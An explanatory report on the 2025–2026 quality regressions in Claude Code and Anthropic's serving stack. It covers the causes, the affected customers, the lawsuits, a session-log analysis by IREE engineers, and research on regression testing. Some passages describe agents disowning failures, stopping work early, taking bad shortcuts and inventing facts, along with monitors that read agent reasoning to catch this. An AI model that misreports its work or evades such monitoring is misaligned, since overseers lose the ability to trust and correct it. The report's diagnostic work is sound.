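The first change was to Claude Code's default effort setting. When Anthropic brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the default to high. For some users, the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which in its own tests had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a more visible selector, but most people stayed on medium, and on 7 April Anthropic restored the higher default.

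Anthropic had explained this change in a message inside the program, which nobody would see during an unattended scheduled job. But a team could have avoided the change. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a 6 March post by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, saying that users could pick another level at any time and that their choice would persist. An engineer who had explicitly chosen high effort would presumably have kept it.

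On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug that made the agent forgetful. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see at each step why it made its previous edits. It also uses prompt caching, in which the server stores the part of a conversation it has already processed, so that reusing that part on the next call costs less. After a period of inactivity, the server discards the stored copy and must reprocess the whole conversation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case described by Cherny, in which a user with 900,000 tokens of context who left for an hour would spend a significant share of their allowance on the next message.

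To make resuming an idle session cheaper, Anthropic meant Claude Code to drop the old reasoning once after an idle hour and then continue as before. Instead, it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the current turn's reasoning was lost. Claude repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The repeated deletions also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran through their allowances faster than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

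The billing migration could easily have triggered this bug. Suppose the engineer plans the migration with the agent at six, goes to dinner and starts the run in the same session at ten. All 2,000 steps then run without the earlier reasoning. At step 40, the model works out that the old library rounds half a cent to the nearest even cent and that the new code must do the same. At step 900, it can still read the code but not the reason for it, so it may replace the rule with a simpler one. The trace should have shown a warning while the answers still looked sensible, because the number of input tokens read from the cache would have dropped after the idle period.

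The last of the changes came with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The new model tended to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and limit final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no regression. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

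A few dozen test tasks are too few to reveal a 3% drop. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran, and with enough of them, one will show a drop by chance. Similar drops in two models make chance a less likely explanation. Going back to the old prompt was easy, so the company didn't need much evidence to do it. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user still found the length instruction in the prompt after Anthropic said it had been removed, and treats this as independent confirmation. But this is one user's account and needs checking before anyone relies on it.

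### Which customers escaped

Claude Code sends requests to the same API (the interface through which programs call the model) as Anthropic's other customers. Each request includes an effort value, a system prompt and, after an idle hour, instructions about which reasoning to discard. The three changes in 2026 altered what Claude Code sent, so they did not affect teams whose own harnesses set these values. Anthropic confirms that the API was unaffected. But the faults did affect teams that used the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. These teams might well consider their harness their own, although Anthropic supplies and updates part of it.

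A private harness gave no protection in August 2025, because the faults were in the servers. Buying Claude through another company's cloud platform did help, because the output corruption and the top-k fault didn't occur there and misrouting was much rarer. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

| Fault | Active | Layer | Who escaped it |
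|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August to 4 September 2025, with rollout of the fix until 18 September | Serving software | Nearly all customers of Vertex AI, most of Bedrock |
| Output corruption | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Serving software | Customers of the cloud platforms |
| Top-k fault | 25 or 26 August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) 2025 | Serving software | Customers of the cloud platforms |
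| Lower effort default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Request settings | API users with their own harness; probably anyone who had set the effort explicitly |
| Lost reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Harness | API users with their own harness; sessions never idle for an hour |
| Length instruction | 16 to 20 April 2026 | System prompt | API users with their own harness |

A team that uses Claude Code rather than its own harness can pin a version, but a pinned version keeps its bugs. Version 2.1.101 fixed the lost reasoning, so a team that had pinned Claude Code in early April would presumably still have had the bug after other users got the fix. The tests for a known-good version should therefore include resuming a session after leaving it idle.

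Reddit users quoted by InfoQ complained that Claude Code passes parts of a task to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than people expect, and that only the detailed log shows it. Anthropic's account doesn't cover this problem. If the users are right, Haiku may carry out some of the critical steps for which a team pinned Opus. One user said that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the agent themselves, but that in an automated pipeline it stays hidden until several tasks later. The run record should therefore include the model that answered each call as well as the one the engineer selected.

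### Why Anthropic's own checks missed them

In both years, Anthropic began investigating because users complained, and it struggled to distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. Users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025, but the company did not open an investigation until late that month. In 2026, it began looking into reports in early March, within days of the change to the effort setting, but did not finish identifying and fixing everything until late April.

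In 2025 Anthropic's evaluations were too noisy, and because Claude often recovers from single mistakes, a model that sometimes received a bad token could still reach the right final answer. In 2026 its evaluations of the length instruction were too narrow to detect the drop, which a wider set found. Its tests of the effort setting did detect slightly lower intelligence, but Anthropic misjudged how much its users would mind.

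Staff use of Claude Code was a weaker test than it should have been because many employees ran builds meant for trying out new features. An internal message-queuing experiment and a change in how the program displayed the model's thinking both made the lost-reasoning bug harder to reproduce. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested public builds. The old workaround had similarly hidden the top-k fault. A test of a whole system can pass because one change hides a fault in another, and removing the first change later may expose a fault the team never knew about.

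Overlapping changes also made the faults harder to identify. Complaints jumped on 29 August 2025, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with a standard change to load balancing. In spring 2026, the lower effort and the lost reasoning overlapped for 12 days. After 10 April there were six days with none of the three faults, and then the length instruction took effect. Nolan's report of a wave of complaints, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026), appeared on 14 April, during those six days. Press coverage is therefore a poor guide to whether tonight's run is safe. One user, Stella Laurenzo, had more direct evidence from the logs of thousands of Claude Code sessions.

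Privacy rules also slowed the investigation in 2025, because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. A company that runs its own agents usually has the right to read their traces, so it can directly compare a good overnight run with a bad one, which Anthropic often couldn't do for its customers.

The lost-reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards it ran its code-review tool again on the changes that had introduced the bug. With access to all the relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is weak evidence against pinning a reviewer for too long, because it concerns a single bug that Anthropic already knew about, and the company doesn't report how many false alarms either model raised. Customers also couldn't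 have used Opus 4.7 to prevent the damage, since it was released six days after the fix.

### What Anthropic changed

After the faults of 2025, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use, and to build tools for investigating complaints without giving engineers free access to private conversations. In 2026 the company could say at once that the API and the serving software were unaffected. The earlier remedies may have helped it do so, but checking the servers wouldn't reveal a poor default setting or a bad line in Claude Code's system prompt.

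Anthropic's April 2026 remedies deal with those layers. More employees now have to use the exact public build. Anthropic says it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and will continue to measure the effect of individual lines. It will also observe any change that might reduce intelligence for a "soak period" before releasing it widely, and will roll it out gradually. It will give the automated reviewer access to more of the surrounding code.

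Gradual release should limit how many people a bad change reaches, but two engineers at the same company might get different behaviour on the same day, which makes their runs harder to compare. One commenter quoted by InfoQ had asked Anthropic to notify users of every change to the system prompt. Anthropic didn't promise that, but it did promise to explain product decisions on X and GitHub.

### Deliberate degradation and the lawsuit

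Many users suspected that Anthropic had made Claude worse on purpose, and Axios reported speculation that it wanted to cut costs or free computing power for Mythos, its most capable model at the time. Computing power was short. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* puts the recent availability of Anthropic's API at 98.95%, compared with a usual standard of 99.99% for cloud services, and reports a 48% rise in the hourly price of rented AI chips. Fortune's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's first response, which had implied that nothing was wrong.

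Anthropic has consistently denied deliberately degrading its models. In 2025 it wrote that it would "never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load". In April 2026 it wrote, "we never intentionally degrade our models", and told Axios that the change to the effort setting was unrelated to computing limits or Mythos.

The evidence supports this denial for the 2025 faults, which look like ordinary engineering errors. It also supports it for the lost reasoning, because that bug defeated the cache and gave the servers more text to process, which used more computing power. The denial is more open to doubt for the intended change. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic wanted to spend as little as possible on idle sessions and used latency as an excuse. The lower effort default was deliberate, and Anthropic knew from its tests that it would reduce quality somewhat.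 The statement about never degrading "our models" is still true if it refers to the model itself, but that distinction may not matter much to subscribers who received less careful answers.

In July 2026, Varona's *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service* (2026), published by the legal news service Law360, reported on a proposed class action in California. The plaintiff argues that Anthropic owes subscribers for the services they lost when it reduced their access to Claude and made technical decisions that lowered its quality. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026), a short newsletter item, describes a complaint by Isabelo Pascual on the same subject. Besides the problems Anthropic had acknowledged, Pascual objects to a change on 26 March that used up subscribers' five-hour allowances faster at peak times. Anthropic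 dropped that rule and raised the limits on 6 May but, according to the complaint, refunded nobody for the weeks before. As the newsletter summarises it, the complaint is about whether subscribers received what they had paid for, and perhaps not about what Anthropic intended.

*Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don’t Control* (Panin, 2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 the dispute had become a consolidated case, *In re Claude Service Degradation Litigation*, which Anthropic was still defending. Panin runs a company that sells computing hardware, and his article urges businesses to run models on their own machines. He writes that Anthropic itself pointed to three changes that it "intentionally degraded", but Anthropic admitted no such intention.

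A different case, *Kahn v. Anthropic*, has got further. A federal judge in San Francisco allowed part of it to proceed in an order dated 6 November (Justia, *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*). The case is about whether advertisements for "5x or 20x more usage" misled buyers of the Max subscription (NDTV, *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*), and the ruling doesn't address the quality of Claude's answers. The degradation case covers people who subscribed to the Pro and Max plans between 4 March and 6 May 2026, so a company that paid by the token to run its agents through the API would have to rely on its own contract.

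## One team's session logs as evidence of a regression: Claude Code, early 2026

On 2 April 2026, three weeks before Anthropic explained the faults in Claude Code, Stella Laurenzo filed issue 42796 on the product's GitHub page. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* gives the issue's title as "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". Laurenzo is senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD and works on IREE, an open-source compiler that translates machine-learning models into code for particular chips. Axios describes other users swapping anecdotes and benchmarks that spring, while Laurenzo's issue included an analysis of 6,852 session files, the logs that Claude Code keeps on a user's machine, and the 234,760 tool calls in them. The analysis is strong evidence that the agents had begun to work differently, but much weaker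 evidence of the cause.

### Who wrote the analysis

TechRadar credited the analysis to Laurenzo's company, and VibeCodeHQ credited it to Laurenzo herself. The issue did come from her account. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* explains that she had linked from LinkedIn to stellaraccident, the GitHub account that posted it. The data came from Ben Vanik, another IREE engineer, who published the full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) and wrote there that Claude produced the report from his data. In the Hacker News discussion of the issue, a user called noxa linked to Vanik's GitHub page and said he was the report's author, so noxa is presumably Vanik.

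The report ends with a first-person note in the name of Claude Opus 4.6, so the model wrote the case that it had itself got worse. Some readers dismissed the report for that reason. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a long commentary, replies that a person built the data pipeline and Claude only formatted the output, but Vanik's own description gives Claude a larger part. A short script can count tool calls reliably, whoever writes it, but the report's prose and arithmetic need more careful checking. For example, the report marks one week as the lowest when a later week is lower, and its main total for one metric is 173, while the categories add up to 149 and the daily figures to 176.

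### What the logs recorded

The best-known figure is the number of file reads per edit, which fell from 6.6 to 2.0 in Vanik's logs. For example, the agent in the billing migration might make five reads before it edits the function that rounds money: the function's file, two files that call the function, the tests and the old library's documentation. If it opened only the file it was about to change, it would make one read.

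A related metric is the share of edits made to files that the model had not read in its recent tool calls. The report doesn't define "recent". A whole-file write creates or replaces an entire file instead of changing a few lines. Self-corrections are phrases such as "oh wait" or "let me reconsider" in the model's output. An interrupt occurs when the user presses Escape to stop the model.

| Metric | 30 Jan to 12 Feb | 13 Feb to 7 Mar | 8 to 23 Mar | 24 Mar to 1 Apr |
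|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 to 2.0 (weekly figures) |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | Not given |
| Whole-file writes, as a share of changes | 4.9% | Not given | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| User interrupts per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

Vanik also wrote a stop hook, a script that Claude Code runs whenever the model tries to end its turn. The script searches the model's last message for more than 30 phrases, such as "should I continue" and "good stopping point". If it finds one, it blocks the stop and instructs the model to carry on. The report counts 173 of these blocks, which it calls violations, in the 17 days after 8 March and none before.

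Every metric in the table changed as one would expect if the agent had become more careless. But they all come from the same logs, so anything that distorted one could have distorted the others. None of them measures whether the code was correct, and the report gives no pass rates, bug counts or list of changes the team had to undo.

### Estimating reasoning that nobody could read

The report argues that Anthropic caused the regression by cutting how much the model reasoned, then hid the evidence. Claude's reasoning arrives in thinking blocks. The example block in Anthropic's documentation contains the reasoning text and a signature, a long string of characters that is meaningless to a human reader. The text began disappearing from Vanik's logs on 5 March, when it was missing from 1.5% of blocks. That share rose to 58.4% on 8 March and 100% from 12 March, while the signatures remained.

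In 7,146 blocks that had both a signature and text, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Claude could therefore estimate the length of the missing text from the signature. Judging by the published figures, Claude multiplied the signature's length by about 0.38, so a signature of 1,464 characters gave an estimate of 553 characters of reasoning. The estimated median length fell from about 2,200 characters before 9 February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first five days of March. From 12 March it was about 600.

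The estimate for February is probably sound, because the text was still in the logs and anyone with access to them could check it. From 12 March the logs had no text to check against, and the method works only if Anthropic didn't change what goes into a signature when it stopped sending the text. It is also unclear what the 0.971 refers to, because Anthropic describes the visible text as a summary of the reasoning, so the signatures may track the length of the summaries rather than the reasoning itself.

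Taken at face value, the estimates count against the report's claim that hiding the reasoning text "correlates precisely" with the loss of quality. The median length of the reasoning had already fallen to 560 characters when nearly all the text was still visible, and it was slightly higher once all of it was hidden.

The report also suggests that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to server load. With signatures grouped by hour of the day, the longest median was 2.6 times the shortest before 8 March and 8.8 times the shortest afterwards. Agent Hypervisor repeats the 8.8 figure as a sign that reasoning had become sensitive to load. But that figure depends on a single hour, 1 a.m., which has 13 blocks. Without that hour and another with only 50 blocks, the medians range from 988 to 2,616 characters, and the ratio is 2.6 again.

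### Boris Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, answered on the issue and copied his answer to Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny (2026). He wrote that the reasoning was hidden to save the time needed to produce summaries, and that this changed only the display, not the reasoning or its budget. The locally stored transcripts no longer contained the reasoning text, so he thought Claude's analysis of them might have missed reasoning that had still taken place.

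That objection applies to the estimates of reasoning but not to the tool calls, because a log records which files the model opened and edited even if it omits the reasoning. The change was also more than cosmetic for teams that monitor their agents. The Hacker News user gck1 had programs that read the reasoning of his unattended agents and interrupted them when certain words appeared, such as "pragmatic", which he had learned often signaled a bad shortcut. A monitor like that can't work if the logs omit the reasoning. Users who noticed that the summaries were missing could restore them with the `showThinkingSummaries` setting.

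Cherny accepted that two other changes could have shortened the reasoning. The first came on 9 February, when Claude Code began to use adaptive thinking by default with the launch of Opus 4.6. This lets the model decide at each turn how long to reason, instead of giving it a fixed budget. The second was the lower effort default, which he dated to 3 March, a day earlier than Anthropic's later account. Agent Hypervisor claims that nobody told users about the lower default, but the message inside the program mentioned it, and Fortune (2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that the changelog had listed it too.

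Noxa rejected both explanations because he had been running with effort at its maximum and adaptive thinking switched off. If he had used those settings from the start, neither default could have affected him, and the report would be evidence of a change that Anthropic has never described. But he doesn't say when he chose them, and people tend to change settings like these after something has gone wrong. A run record would have shown when he chose them.

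Another user, JamesSwift, then sent in five conversations. Cherny read them and found that every request had used high effort. On the turns where the model had invented facts, including the version of a payment company's API and a list of software packages, adaptive thinking had produced no reasoning. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny recommended switching adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated. One user reported a huge improvement after doing so, but JamesSwift tried it and still got poor results.

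This is the most specific evidence of a fault in the exchange, but it comes from somebody else's sessions, and a user picked those conversations because they had gone badly. Showing whether skipping the reasoning caused the errors would also require knowing how often the model skipped it and got the answer right, as it presumably does on many easy turns. Anthropic's account of 23 April doesn't list adaptive thinking among its three causes. Willison (2026) concluded from that account that the models were not to blame. That is a fair reading of the three faults, but it doesn't settle what happened in February, when the model began to decide how long to reason.

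### Most of the fall came in February

The report gives reads per edit for each week as well as for the longer periods:

| Week beginning | 26 Jan | 2 Feb | 9 Feb | 16 Feb | 23 Feb | 2 Mar | 9 Mar | 16 Mar | 23 Mar | 30 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads per edit | 21.8 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The logs start on Friday 30 January, so the 21.8 covers only three days and is best ignored. The ratio fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.0 in the week of 23 March. By the week of 23 February, before Claude Code lowered its default effort, it had already fallen by 3.1, or 72% of the total drop. Anthropic acknowledged two other faults, but the lost reasoning began only a week before the logs end, and the length instruction came after they end. The acknowledged faults therefore can't explain most of the fall, although lower effort may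 have contributed to the later drop from about 3 to about 2.

The timing fits adaptive thinking better. The report's baseline for reasoning length ends on 8 February, the day before the new default took effect, and by late February the estimate had fallen by two thirds. The ratio of reads to edits fits slightly less well, because it was still 5.2 in the week of the change and fell to 2.8 the following week.

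Adaptive thinking also came with a new model. The report doesn't separate its figures by model, and its "good" period runs to 12 February, so that period may mix two models and two ways of allocating reasoning. If Vanik's sessions moved to Opus 4.6 around 9 February, the upgrade is the first suspect, and pinning the previous Opus would have prevented that upgrade. In that case the logs would record an ordinary regression between versions.

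Whatever the cause, a weekly count would have shown by Sunday 22 February that the ratio had fallen to less than half its level of three weeks before. That was two weeks before the first complaint about quality, which the report dates to 8 March, and 39 days before Laurenzo filed the issue. Nobody was counting at the time, and Vanik's figures come from old logs that Claude searched afterwards.

### Thirteen times as many edits

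The report doesn't give the total number of edits in each period, but it can be estimated from the edits to unread files. From 30 January to 12 February, 72 such edits made up 6.2% of the total, which was therefore about 1,160. From 8 to 23 March, 5,028 made up 33.7% of a total of about 14,900. The agents made nearly 13 times as many edits in the second period, which was only two days longer, so it is unlikely that the team was giving them the same work.

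Vanik confirms that the work had changed. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of IREE. Encouraged by the results, he increased this in early March to five to ten or more at a time, across ten projects, with agents that started their own subagents. The subagents made 26% of March's requests.

A change in the mix of work could explain the entire fall. Suppose the original kind of work continued in March as before, with 1,160 edits and 6.6 reads per edit. The overall ratio would drop to 2.0 if the other 13,740 edits averaged 1.6 reads each, which is plausible for routine changes. In the billing migration, the agent may read six files per edit while it works out how the old library handles dates, then one file per edit when it applies the answer to the next 200 files. The ratio would fall by more than 80% during the night even though nothing had gone wrong.

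Subagents can also lower the ratio, depending on how the script counts. If a subagent reads eight files and sends the main agent a summary, the main agent may edit a file it hasn't opened itself. A script that counts only calls to the file-reading tool will also miss files that the model reads by printing them with a shell command. New projects need new files, which would raise the share of whole-file writes.

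However, the data contain one piece of evidence that volume alone did not drive the ratio down. The share of tool calls that were edits implies about 1,200 calls a day in the first period, 6,000 a day between 8 and 23 March, and only 1,400 a day (about 13,000 in total) over the last nine days, after Vanik had given up running many agents at once. If volume had been the cause, the ratio should have recovered in those nine days, but it stayed between 1.6 and 2.0. The kind of work may still have been different. Figures for a single project, such as the IREE component logged as iree-loom, would have shown whether the ratio fell there too.

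In any case, the baseline from before the decline covers only two weeks, and the second may already include the new model. Vanik sent more prompts in January than in either of the next two months, but he lost most of that month's logs. The report says Claude deleted them, while noxa pointed out on Hacker News that Claude Code removes old session files by default, after 20 days by his account. He advised people to raise the limit to 365 days.

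The most dramatic numbers in the report are the least reliable. It lists 1,498 requests to the model in February and 119,341 in March, at estimated costs of $345 and $42,121. Agent Hypervisor repeats these costs as the price of the same human effort before and after. But the report's table also shows that Vanik sent 5,608 prompts in February, and every prompt needs at least one request, so the February count is missing at least 4,000 requests. It is probably missing far more, since the first two weeks of logs alone contain about 16,000 tool calls. The figures therefore can't show how much the cost rose.

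### Why the stop hook counted zero

Vanik wrote the stop hook in response to the behaviour it detects, and he added each phrase after an incident in which the model had used it. The hook didn't exist before 8 March, so its count of zero before then doesn't measure how the model behaved in February. The report contains evidence that the behaviour began earlier. Vanik corrected the model for disowning a failure, the hook's largest category, six times before 8 March and 13 times afterwards. That rise is much less striking than the hook's rise from 0 to 173. Running the same list of phrases over the February logs would have taken a few minutes and given a fair comparison.

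The count also depends on which phrases are on the list. The hook treats any final message containing "pre-existing" as a violation, on the grounds that all tests pass in the shared version of the code, so the agent must have caused any failure. That rule is reasonable if the tests do all pass. In the billing migration, however, an agent might correctly report that a test was failing before it started, and the hook would send it to repair unrelated code overnight. One Hacker News user said that Claude had correctly identified old faults in his projects. Agent Hypervisor says the hook had no false positives, but Vanik's report doesn't claim this.

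The hook is more convincing as a tool for unattended runs than as evidence. It needs no access to the model's reasoning, and it acts immediately. After blocking one attempt to stop, it allows the next, so the agent can't get caught in an endless loop.

### Signals that need nobody watching

Vanik was at his keyboard for much of this period. Several of his metrics depend on a user being present, so they would be unavailable for an overnight run.

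| Signal | Available with nobody present | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads per edit | Yes | More routine work, subagents, files read by shell command |
| Edits to unread files | Yes | The same, and the choice of how far back to look |
| Repeated edits to one file | Yes | Planned changes in several steps |
| Stop-hook violations | Yes | Additions to the list of phrases, truthful reports of old faults |
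| User interrupts | No | How closely somebody is watching |
| Frustration and corrections in prompts | No | The user's mood, expectations and workload |

The number of interrupts depends on how closely someone is watching as well as on how the agent behaves. There were only about 15 in the first period, because Vanik was leaving his agents to work for half an hour or more at a time. Between 8 and 23 March there were about 570, or 36 a day. In the last nine days they fell to roughly 16 a day, but tool calls fell faster, so the rate per thousand calls nearly doubled. That rate rose twelvefold from the first period to the last, partly because Vanik had stopped trusting his agents and was watching each one more closely. On the night of the billing migration, with nobody watching, the rate would be zero however badly the agent behaved.

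The measures of frustration are even weaker evidence. The share of Vanik's prompts with signs of annoyance rose from 5.8% to 9.8%, which suggests he was having a worse time. The report also emphasizes a 642% increase in the word "simplest". That figure refers to Vanik's own prompts, where the published rates imply 4 uses before 8 March and 19 after. Agent Hypervisor mistakenly attributes it to the model's replies. In the model's output, the word rose from 2.7 to 6.3 uses per 1,000 tool calls, a much smaller increase.

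Repeated edits are a promising but unproven sign of a regression. The report defines them as three or more changes to the same file in quick succession, which often means the model is guessing again after each failed guess. The pattern occurred in every period, according to the report, which gives no numbers. It does describe one change: the model used to read other code between the edits and later didn't. A useful counter would therefore record both the edits and the reads between them.

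A harness can easily detect edits to unread files by keeping a list of the files the model has opened and checking it whenever the model asks to edit a file. The list has to include files the model read through shell commands or searches, or the check will raise false alarms. It should also drop a file when the harness trims that file's contents from the conversation, because a model that read the rounding rules at step 40 may no longer have them in its context at step 900. Agent Hypervisor considered such a check after the incident but put it off, partly because keeping the list correct across many tool calls takes work.

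The team can use a change in any of these signals to decide where to look. A low ratio of reads to edits is harmless when the agent is renaming variables, but would be a good reason to stop and read the trace when it is working on the rounding function. The signals are therefore worth comparing only between runs, or parts of runs, that involve the same kind of task.

### The comparison that would have settled it

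Neither side ran the test that could have separated the possible causes. It would begin with a few dozen real tasks from early February, each with a copy of the code as it stood before the work and an automatic check of the result. The team would then run every task several times under configurations that differ in one respect:

| Configuration | Model | Reasoning | Effort | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
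| A | Previous Opus | Fixed budget | High | Visible |
| B | Opus 4.6 | Fixed budget | High | Visible |
| C | Opus 4.6 | Adaptive | High | Visible |
| D | Opus 4.6 | Adaptive | Medium | Visible |
| E | Opus 4.6 | Adaptive | High | Hidden |

Comparing A with B would measure the effect of the new model, B with C the effect of adaptive thinking, and C with D the effect of the lower effort default. If C and E gave the same results, Cherny would be right that hiding the text made no difference to the work. Running the configurations in random order on the same days would prevent a bad day on Anthropic's servers from counting against only one of them. The results should include the number of tasks passed as well as reads per edit, because a model that reads less but gets the same answers has only become faster.

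The separation isn't perfect. According to Agent Hypervisor, switching off adaptive thinking in Opus 4.6 also stops the model from reasoning between tool calls, so B and C would differ in two ways. A replay in April also can't reproduce a server fault that Anthropic fixed in March. If all five configurations performed equally well, the most likely remaining explanations would be the change in Vanik's workload or a server fault that had since been fixed.

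On Hacker News, the user Majromax asked noxa to run a smaller version of this test, sending the same prompts once through the Claude Code subscription and once through the paid API. This would have directly tested noxa's belief that Anthropic had limited reasoning on subscriptions without saying so. Any work that Claude Code passed to Haiku, the practice behind the Reddit complaints that InfoQ reported, would have needed its own check, because Vanik's figures don't separate those calls from the rest.

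Another set of logs from the same weeks shows that a change is easier to identify when the logs record the setting itself. Agent Hypervisor describes Sean Swanson's analysis of 119,866 calls to Anthropic's API, each of which recorded how long the server kept its stored copy of the conversation. From 1 February to 5 March, the period was always an hour. Copies kept for five minutes began to reappear on 6 and 7 March, and from 8 March they made up between 83% and 93% of what the server stored. Swanson could therefore date the change to within two days without inferring it from the model's behaviour. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic defended the change as part of continuing work on efficiency.

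## Old version against new: what regression tests can detect

The dispute over Claude Code lacked a regression test, in which a team runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and checks which results change. Programmers usually run such tests on software that gives the same output every time, so a single new failure means something broke. A language model's output varies from run to run, and almost every upgrade turns some right answers into wrong ones. A team therefore has to decide how many new failures are too many, and how many tasks it needs to run to detect them.

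### Better on average, worse on some tasks

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, argued early on for regression tests on models that a provider can change. They asked five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to decide whether online comments were toxic, using four differently worded prompts and two collections of text, one of 1,000 general comments and one of 174 GitHub discussions. They treated every pair of versions as a possible upgrade, which gave 80 combinations of upgrade, prompt and collection. Accuracy fell in 47 of them, and by more than 5% in 33 of those.

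Those counts are a poor guide to how often a real upgrade goes wrong, because each version appears in four of the ten pairs. Only one pair, the March and June 2023 snapshots of `gpt-3.5-turbo`, was an update that customers could have received without changing the model name. After that update, accuracy on the general comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the plainest prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two worked examples. A team that tests a new model only with the prompt it tuned for the old one may reject a model that would do better with different wording.

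Average accuracy can also mislead. Because 959 of the 1,000 general comments were harmless, a program that always answered "non-toxic" would have scored 95.9%, higher than any version scored with any prompt. The upgrade from `text-davinci-002` to `text-davinci-003` raised average accuracy on those comments by 11.8 points and lowered it by 16.8 points on the GitHub discussions, 43% of which were toxic. A model that had only become less likely to call anything toxic would produce both results. GPT-4's default answer on prime numbers had similarly changed without any clear change in skill.

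Ma and colleagues recommend testing on slices, or groups of similar cases, and counting a regression only when a slice's score falls by more than a set amount. On GitHub, 90% of the regressions were in toxic discussions. But their finer slices are too small to prove much; the one for abuse aimed at code has about 16 discussions.

They also ran each input 20 times to see how consistent the answers were. In 63.8% of the regressions, all 20 answers agreed. Rerunning the model, or flagging only inputs where its answers vary, would therefore miss most regressions.

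Newer models show the same mixture of gains and losses. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive releases of openly published models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In all ten comparisons on programming problems, the newer model solved more problems overall but failed between 10% and 25% of those its predecessor had solved. In the most extreme case, version 0.3 of Mistral's model scored 1.8 points higher than version 0.2 on a set of hard mathematics problems but failed 248 of the 449 that version 0.2 had solved. Each model answered each problem once, so luck may explain some of the older models' successes. Updates to the much larger models behind current agents may also cause fewer such failures.

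### Format failures across seven Claude models

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) turns testing by slice into a procedure for accepting or refusing an upgrade. A team following it writes down what its application requires, called a production contract, and groups its tests by the kind of damage a failure would do. A compatibility gate then blocks any version that misses a requirement in any group, even if its average score is good. In the paper's example, generated database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, all JSON (a structured text format that programs read) must be valid, and the security tests must find no violations.

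One study ran regression tests on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, using 25 programming prompts. Code for authentication and database queries was stable, but output for tasks with a fixed format changed more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of metadata, and Haiku 3.5 added explanations to replies that should have contained only code. Any of these could stop a pipeline, even though a human reader would find the answer usable.

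The trial was too small to show how common such failures are. Chishti and colleagues ran each prompt by hand three to five times in Claude's web interface, which doesn't expose fixed version identifiers, and they report no failure rates. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day, which they take as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. But they found that the same prompt could pass in one run and fail in another, so ordinary variation explains the failure equally well.

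Five runs are far too few to test a requirement of perfect formatting. A version that breaks the format one time in five would still produce five clean runs 33% of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a team needs about 300 clean runs in a row. That many runs is practical for a short reply that a program can check, but not for an overnight job.

### Why a team can't test only the risky tasks

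Testers could run far fewer tasks if some signal identified the ones a new version was likely to break. Sheng and Lu tested several such signals. One was the new model's confidence (the probability it assigns to its own answer). Others compared the two versions, such as by measuring how much more probable a given answer was under one than under the other. They scored each signal by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen broken answer as riskier than a randomly chosen intact one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

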